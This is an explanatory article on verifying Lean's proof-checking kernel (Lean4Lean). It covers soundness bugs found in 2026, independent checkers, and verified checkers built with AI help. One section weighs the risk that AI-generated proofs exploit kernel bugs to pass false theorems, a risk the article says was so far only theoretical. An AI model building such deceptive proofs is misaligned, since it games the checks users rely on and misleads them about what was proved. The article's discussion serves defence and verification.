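- `isDefEqCore` compares two well-typed expressions. If it returns true, they must be equal. If it returns false, nothing follows.

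The proof term for a1i, the theorem that a implies (b implies a), shows why even simple code takes work to verify. The typing rules handle its four λs one at a time. The kernel instead strips off all four in one loop, gives each variable a fresh name, finds the type of what remains, and adds four "for all" binders to that type. This avoids walking through the body again at every λ, which would take quadratic time on long chains. To prove the loop correct, Carneiro has to describe exactly what holds when it is partway through. He also has to show that the counter for fresh names never decreases, or two different variables could get the same name.

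A further difficulty is that the kernel may never finish. In the 2019 version of his theory, Carneiro left it to future work to prove that simplification always ends. The following year, Andreas Abel and Thierry Coquand published a counterexample for theories like Lean's. Lean4Lean therefore stops with an error if calls among the four functions nest more than 1,000 deep. That limit is high enough for all of Mathlib, and it lets Carneiro prove the specifications by induction on call depth, assuming that the nested calls meet their specifications and proving that the outer call does too.

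### The overflow bug

In June 2025, Carneiro was trying to prove a lemma about a small function that checks whether an expression contains a variable bound outside it. The kernel uses this information constantly. For example, if a function's body doesn't mention the argument, the kernel can simplify an application of that function by returning the body.

Searching the whole expression every time would be slow, so Lean stores the answer with each expression. It numbers each variable by how many binders lie between it and the binder it belongs to, and records the largest such number that points outside the expression, plus one, or 0 if no variable points outside. Lean keeps this record in 20 bits of a 64-bit field, so it can be at most 1,048,575. But expressions can be nested to any depth, so Carneiro could not prove his lemma that the record is always right without dealing with larger numbers.

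Lean's developers had added an overflow check for this case. When the number was too large, the code called `panic!`, Lean's function for reporting an internal error. But `panic!` prints a message and continues with a default value instead of stopping the program. The default for this field is 0, which means that the expression contains no outside variables, so the rest of the kernel would wrongly treat every shortcut as safe.

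Carneiro worked backwards from the failed lemma to a proof of False. The version in the paper uses universe levels, the numbers that Lean attaches to its universes to keep them apart, which have a similar stored field. Let

f(ℓ) = max(0, ℓ)

so that f(ℓ) is always equal to ℓ. Now apply f to a level variable u about 16.8 million times (2²⁴). The result is still equal to u, but the nesting is so deep that the field overflows, and Lean treats the result as if it had no variable in it. An expression without variables has the same value whatever u is, so Lean accepts that the expression built from u equals the one built from v. With 0 for u and 1 for v, this gives

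U₀ ≡ U₁

where U₀ is Prop, the universe of propositions, and U₁ is the universe of ordinary types such as the Booleans. A contradiction is then close at hand. If the two universes are equal, the type of Booleans is also a proposition, and true and false are two proofs of it. Lean treats all proofs of a proposition as equal, so true equals false.

Ordinary tests would probably not have found this bug, since nobody writes a universe level nested 16 million deep by accident. Running Lean4Lean next to the official kernel would not have helped either, because both rely on the same stored field. The bug is good evidence for Carneiro's view that verification catches faults that the other two safeguards miss, although a checker with its own data type for expressions might have avoided it.

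The developers fixed the bug by moving the error into C++ code, where it crashes the program before anything can use the wrong value. They also hid the definition of the stored field from Lean's logic. Carneiro considers the fix incomplete because the function that reads the 20 bits still has a visible definition, from which one can prove that its result is always below 2²⁰. The true number has no such bound, so the statement that the two always agree is false in Lean's logic, even though no running program can now reach a case where they differ. Lean4Lean's correctness proof still assumes that statement. Anything follows from a false assumption, so readers have to trust that the proof uses this one only for expressions that can occur.

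### The consistency theorem and its faulty lemma

A proof that the kernel follows the typing rules would mean little if the rules themselves allowed a proof of False. Carneiro addressed this problem in his 2019 master's thesis, *The Type Theory of Lean*, by interpreting Lean's logic in set theory. Each type becomes a set, with a true proposition becoming a set with one element and a false one becoming the empty set. The main theorem is that every expression of a given type becomes an element of that type's set. A proof of False would therefore become an element of the empty set, which has no elements.

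The higher universes need very large sets, because users can keep building new types inside a universe without ever leaving it. For these sets Carneiro uses inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes too large to reach by the usual ways of building bigger sets from smaller ones. ZFC does not prove that such cardinals exist, so he shows only that Lean is consistent if ZFC with n of them is consistent for every natural number n. Any one Lean proof mentions only finitely many universes, so it needs only finitely many of these cardinals. The converse also holds because Lean can model ZFC with any finite number of inaccessibles, which means that a weaker assumption would not have been enough.

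By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Lean cannot prove its own soundness without further assumptions. A complete verification of Lean4Lean must therefore either prove only that the program follows the typing rules, or assume something stronger than Lean, such as enough inaccessible cardinals, and prove that the rules are sound. Carneiro plans to prove both results.

The thesis also contained a proof of unique typing, the claim that if an expression has both type α and type β, then α ≡ β. The typing rules refer to equality and the equality rules refer to typing, so to avoid a circular argument, Carneiro sorted derivations into levels by how often they switch between the two, then argued by induction on the level. Suppose that e has a derivation at level i and contains a variable x, and that e′ has a derivation at level j. The proof relied on a lemma that replacing x with e′ in e gives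 an expression with a derivation at level max(i, j), but in general Carneiro can only get i + j. That level may be above those the induction has covered, so the argument fails.

He found the gap when he tried to formalise the proof in Lean. He still believes unique typing is true, but the Lean4Lean paper now lists it as a conjecture, along with related claims (for example, that two universes are equal only if their levels are equal). The consistency result still holds because the thesis also describes a way to build the set-theoretic interpretation without unique typing.

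However, the correctness of some of the kernel's shortcuts depends on the conjecture. For instance, the kernel may find that e₁ equals e₂ at type α and that e₂ equals e₃ at type β, and conclude that e₁ equals e₃. The rules permit this only if the two types match, which unique typing would guarantee. If the conjecture were false, Carneiro would have to justify such steps another way or change the kernel. For now, he assumes it in the verification and has asked other type theorists to help prove it.

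### How far the verification has got

In the paper that Carneiro published in 2026, the main body of the checker is verified: he has proved that the four functions meet their specifications, given unique typing and the assumption about the stored field. He lists the following as unfinished:

- inductive types, such as the natural numbers, lists and trees, and direct access to the fields of a record
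- unique typing and the related conjectures
- an experimental algorithm for deciding whether two universe levels are equal
- adding declarations to the environment

Carneiro considers the last of these the most significant, because nobody can use a kernel without adding declarations to it. He has proved that Lean4Lean checks expressions correctly, but only against an environment already known to be good. The gap for inductive types also matters a lot in practice, since almost every Lean definition uses them. The checker has complete code for them, including nested ones, but the theory doesn't yet define which equalities a valid inductive type should add. The bug that Lean4Lean shared with the official kernel in 2026 was in this unverified part, and de Moura thinks Carneiro would have found it while trying to finish the proof.

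The most similar project is MetaRocq, which aims to build a verified checker for Rocq in Rocq itself. Its developers have proved more, including that their checker accepts every valid proof in the part of the logic it covers, but the checker still lacks features it needs to check Rocq's standard library. Carneiro first built a checker that could handle real libraries and left the proofs for later. He can't directly reuse MetaRocq's proofs because Lean's rule that all proofs of a proposition are equal makes equality depend on typing in a way that Rocq's rules do not.

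Work on Lean4Lean sped up in late 2026. In October, de Moura announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that Lean now comes with four additional kernels, including Lean4Lean, whose verification he expected to be complete within months. Another of the four, con-leche, already had a machine-checked consistency proof that uses Carneiro's set-theoretic interpretation, so the central idea of the 2019 thesis no longer rests on a pen-and-paper argument alone. On 3 December, Breitner mentioned rumours in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI had finished the missing theory for Lean4Lean, but the work was still unpublished.

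## What the kernel bugs of 2026 showed about independent checkers

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Kumar's proof was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a copy of nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False, and Lean's developers had a fix an hour after that.

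### Two bugs in one proof

The kernel mishandled nested inductive types. For a tree whose nodes hold lists of trees, the kernel replaces "list of trees" with an auxiliary type and type-checks that instead. However, some container types take an argument that their contents never mention. The replacement drops this argument, so the kernel never checked it, and a user could put a meaningless expression there and derive False from it. Lean's front end does check such arguments, so to exploit the bug, a user has to write a program that sends the definition straight to the kernel.

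Nanoda checked the argument that the kernel skipped, but it had a different bug. An expression that reads a field of a record names the record's type, and nanoda did not verify that name. De Moura explains in his postmortem of 1 August that the old nanoda inspected the expression in Kumar's proof that the kernel never inspected, but wrongly accepted it. Jeremy Chen had reported nanoda's bug, and Bailey's project had a fix about a week before Gopinathan's report, so only an out-of-date copy accepted the proof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Breitner suggested that both bugs surfaced at about the same time because models strong enough to find them had become available.

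Lean4Lean shared the kernel's bug because its code was a port of the kernel's. It now rejects the proof of False, according to the Lean Kernel Arena's results for *Test "nested-unused-param"*, which the Arena's maintainers added after the incident.

The release note for version 4.32.2 in the Lean Language Reference (2026) says that the bug also worked against comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for untrusted proofs. Comparator checks that a proof establishes exactly the intended statement, but it relied on the same kernel, so it had the same flaw.

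Some people proposed restricting the programs that can send definitions to the kernel. De Moura called this misguided, because an attacker could bypass the front end by writing the compiled files directly or altering the computer's memory. He wants the kernel to reject bad definitions by itself, in its own process. Carneiro had designed Metamath Zero the same way.

### More bugs in the official kernel

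Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. It found further programming mistakes, which the developers fixed in six sets of changes. De Moura reports that nanoda caught all the mistakes. Like the Collatz bug, they were reachable only by sending definitions directly to the kernel.

The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* demonstrates another soundness bug from that summer. The official kernel kept a record of expressions it had already found to be equal, but used it only when two expressions had the same hash, a short number computed from each expression. The result of an equality check could therefore depend on whether the hashes happened to match. In the test, the kernel gets one answer when it works out the statement of an induction principle and another when it works out how the principle computes, which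 leads to a proof of False. Version 4.33.0 accepted the proof, as did the nightly build of 1 August, the day de Moura published his postmortem.

Nanoda and Lean4Lean both reject this proof. But the coincidences in the proof depend on names that the official kernel generates internally. Lean4Lean might reject the proof only because it generates different names, so its rejection is weak evidence that the port was free of the underlying fault.

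### Did a second checker ever catch anything?

In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (30 July), Paulson (2026) used the Collatz case to attack the practice of storing proofs so that other programs can check them. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Because stored proofs take up so much memory, he compared the practice to "driving everywhere pulling a spare car on a trailer" and then finding that the spare doesn't work either.

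De Moura answers that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false proof needed a different bug in each of two programs. He adds that users have to keep both programs up to date.

The record supports Paulson if "detected" means that someone discovered a kernel bug by routinely running a second checker. That did not happen in any of the cases de Moura describes. People and AI systems went looking for faults, and the question of whether nanoda would reject the resulting proofs came afterwards. The 2025 overflow bug is no exception, because Carneiro found it through verification rather than by running Lean4Lean.

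However, a second checker that stops false proofs is useful even if it never discovers a bug. An up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected Kumar's proof, and nanoda caught all the mistakes that the cybersecurity system found. Paulson could not have taken those results into account, because he published his post two days before de Moura reported them.

De Moura's argument has a weakness too. Two checkers with unrelated bugs protect very well against honest mistakes, because one mistake is very unlikely to trigger both bugs. But someone who knows of a bug in each can write one proof that exploits both. The Collatz bug made this particularly easy, because the kernel ignored an entire expression, so an attacker could choose one that would fool the other checker. A second independent checker therefore makes an attack harder, but the chance of a successful attack is not simply the product of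 two small probabilities.

Lean4Lean shows why independence matters. An attacker who had found the Collatz bug in the official kernel could have used the same bug to deceive Lean4Lean. Running Lean4Lean could still have caught a mistake specific to the C++ code, but not an error in the algorithm that Carneiro had copied.

Comparing proof checkers reveals where they disagree, but someone still has to decide which one is right. When Breitner (2026), in *Lean Kernel Arena*, introduced the Arena in January, nanoda accepted theorems whose statements were not propositions, while the official kernel and Lean4Lean rejected them. Nobody could prove False that way, but Breitner thought the checkers should agree, since there was little besides the official kernel to serve as a specification. By February, writing tests for the Arena had helped to uncover and fix issues in both external checkers.

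### Is the kernel too large?

Paulson also complains that Lean and similar systems build too much into the kernel. In set theory or the simpler logic of Isabelle/HOL, one derives inductive types and recursive functions from a few principles. This is laborious, but a mistake in the derivation cannot cause a contradiction, because the kernel checks every step. Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, though fewer than "certain other systems". He recommends HOL Light, HOL4 or Candle (a verified version of HOL Light) to people who care most about soundness.

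The Collatz bug fits this complaint well, since it was in a feature that Lean 4's developers had added to the old kernel. Carneiro diagnoses Rocq's bugs similarly, so he agrees with Paulson here.

But Paulson goes further and blames stored proofs, arguing that only logics with proof objects seem to need everything in the kernel. Metamath Zero is a counterexample, since it stores complete proofs and its checker has no built-in inductive types. Lean's kernel is large because of the logic its designers chose and the computation they wanted it to perform, so discarding the proofs would not make it smaller.

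Paulson also wondered why systems like Lean can't derive such features from a more basic calculus. Breitner has since done much of this. In his post on the Riemann proof, he recounts announcing a tool on 17 August that constructs any Lean inductive type from five basic ones, including the natural numbers and equality, and proves that the construction obeys the expected computation rules. The remaining difficulty in replacing the built-in types with these constructions is that the kernel applies its own rules automatically when it compares two expressions, whereas a proof has to invoke a proved equation explicitly.

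### Proofs written to deceive

Lean's official guidance, *Validating a Lean Proof* in the Lean Language Reference, now distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the user. It counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. Rute (2025) had asked for a checking tool that people could reasonably trust with AI-generated proofs, proof bounties and gigantic libraries. He advised anyone who wanted more assurance to run several external checkers or help Carneiro finish Lean4Lean.

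The danger from AI systems acting on their own has so far been theoretical. In December, Breitner wrote that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless explicitly asked to. He had seen AI models become very good at finding such bugs, and he mentioned that other proof assistants were affected too.

When Carneiro writes in the Lean4Lean paper that his target is proofs found in practice, "not adversarial inputs", he is discussing the speed of equality checking. The remark doesn't necessarily mean that he never intended to deal with attackers. An attacker could use a very slow input to make the checker time out, but a timeout does not make a false theorem pass.

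The other remark comes from the 2023 discussion of the random Boolean, where Carneiro wrote that "the goal is not defense against malicious agents", but to make accidental memory errors less likely in teams of fallible people. He and Mac Malone were discussing whether every feature that can corrupt memory carries a visible marker such as `unsafe`. Malone pointed out that a program could swap out compiled code without such a marker. This worried Carneiro less because he was thinking of colleagues' mistakes, not deliberate harm.

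Neither remark is about whether a checker should withstand a dishonest proof. Carneiro answers that question in Metamath Zero, where he imagines a competition for proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows entries sent in bad faith. His approach was therefore designed for adversaries from early on, but Lean4Lean in its present form only partly achieves that aim. Because it is a port, it gives an attacker few new obstacles. A finished correctness proof would make it strong against attackers, since it would cover every possible input, including those that nobody would write by accident.

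### Four more kernels

Lean's developers responded first by adding the exploits to the Arena's tests and making nanoda a default part of comparator's public website. In October, version 4.35.0 introduced the command `lake check`, which exports a project's proofs as data and rechecks them in a sandbox with a stripped-down version of the official kernel. With the option `--paranoid`, it also runs nanoda, Lean4Lean, two new checkers called con-leche and con-ron, and a variant of the official kernel that is meant to stop if its memory becomes corrupted. The ordinary version might silently give a wrong answer in that case.

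Con-leche grew out of an experiment that Breitner began on 30 July. He didn't want to wait for Carneiro to finish verifying Lean4Lean, so he asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to modify nanoda so that it would justify each step with a proof in set theory. For example, if the checker simplified one expression to another, it would have to prove that both stood for the same set. A small system in the style of Edinburgh LCF, the architecture that Paulson favours, built the proofs. The modified checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow to be practical, and Breitner abandoned it.

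Con-leche needs to be justified only once. Claude wrote the checker in Lean and proved it consistent under Breitner's close supervision. De Moura explains that "consistent" means that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. This model follows the one Carneiro devised for Lean in 2019. False has no proof in the model, so con-leche can never accept a proof of False. The theorem connects the program directly to the model, whereas Carneiro's planned verification of Lean4Lean would first show that the program follows Lean's typing rules.

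The theorem assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent. It also relies on Lean's official kernel, which checked the proof, and this brings back the circularity Carneiro warned about in 2019. Other checkers reduce this risk. One of the Arena's valid test files, con-leche, appears to be an export of the project itself, and both nanoda and Lean4Lean accept it.

The theorem is also about the source code, while users run a compiled program that depends on Lean's compiler and runtime. The string-slicing bug that Ilunga described in September was in Lean's runtime and affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. He found it while experimenting with GPT-5.6 for code review. A similar bug in a function that con-leche uses could make the program behave differently from the code that Claude verified.

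Breitner added con-ron, a Rust translation of con-leche, to guard against faults in Lean's compiler, runtime and large-number library. Rust's versions are very unlikely to contain the same faults. He used AI to write the translation, then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that it follows con-leche's checking algorithm. Sharing an algorithm would normally make con-ron a poor check on con-leche, but here the consistency proof covers the algorithm.

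The extra assurance doesn't cost speed. When de Moura announced con-leche, it needed 0.69 times as many instructions as the official kernel to check Mathlib, and took about 100 seconds with eight threads. By late November, the Lean Kernel Arena was comparing 36 checkers. Its results for the official kernel and the four that now come with Lean were as follows:

| Checker | Language | Invalid files rejected (of 97) | Valid files accepted (of 150) | Time on Mathlib |
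|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | C++ | 97 | 150 | 33.7 min |
| nanoda | Rust | 97 | 148 | 16.0 min |
| Lean4Lean | Lean | 97 | 143 | 40.3 min |
| con-leche | Lean | 94 | 144 | 17.0 min |
| con-ron | Rust | 94 | 144 | 9.55 min |

The Arena calculates the times from instruction counts, so they do not reflect the use of several threads. Con-leche and con-ron did not accept any of the invalid files. They declined to process three of these and six of the valid ones.

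### The Riemann hypothesis

The new checkers soon had an important proof to check. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a Lean library of 17 million lines. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) recorded the results of that day's checks as they came in. Nanoda accepted the exported proof in 27 minutes and 42 seconds on 80 threads. Con-leche accepted the proof's roughly 1.5 million declarations in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads.

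Lean4Lean checked the compiled files and accepted all 175,187 modules. Five first exceeded its default step limit on long computations but passed after Sutherland raised the limit. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0 declined the proof because they did not support one of its inductive types, so Sutherland used a newer con-leche.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in the proof. By then the official kernel, several third-party checkers and two verified checkers, con-leche and con-ron, had accepted the export. The verified checkers also addressed the possibility that Lean's logic itself was inconsistent. Unverified checkers could not, because every checker that correctly implemented an inconsistent logic would accept a proof of False. Con-leche's consistency theorem rules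 this out for any proof it accepts, given the set theory it assumes.

The communities also confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, since a kernel cannot check whether a statement is the intended one. This step is easy to neglect. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI published Lean code with about 290 of its mathematical results in October, and that in around 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem.

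The case also partly supports Paulson's complaint about memory. The exported proof takes up 61.6 gigabytes, and con-leche needs about 50 gigabytes of memory to check it. De Moura admits that the current method will not scale to the libraries of a billion lines or more that people are now proposing. Lean's developers are working on more compact files and on external checkers that recheck only what has changed. Still, the stored proof let many people use different programs to examine an extraordinary claim within a day, without trusting Alpöge's code or the AI that wrote it.

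### Where Lean4Lean stands

The public verification of Lean4Lean was still unfinished at the start of December 2026. The rumours that Breitner mentioned come from the Lean Zulip forum and concern only the metatheory, the part of the project about Lean's logic. He says the work is still unpublished because AI did it, but doesn't say whether it settles the unique typing conjecture.

Even a complete metatheory would not by itself complete the verification, because parts of the program were also unverified as of Carneiro's 2026 paper. Meanwhile, Arthur Adjedj is simplifying the logic of the official kernel, and Breitner is updating con-leche and its proof to match. Lean4Lean will presumably have to change too.

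Con-leche has made Lean4Lean's verification less urgent for people who only want a particular proof checked by a verified checker. But the C++ kernel that Lean users rely on every day works differently inside, so con-leche's theorem gives little direct evidence about it. The best evidence for that kernel would still be a finished correctness proof of Lean4Lean, which is a close copy of it.
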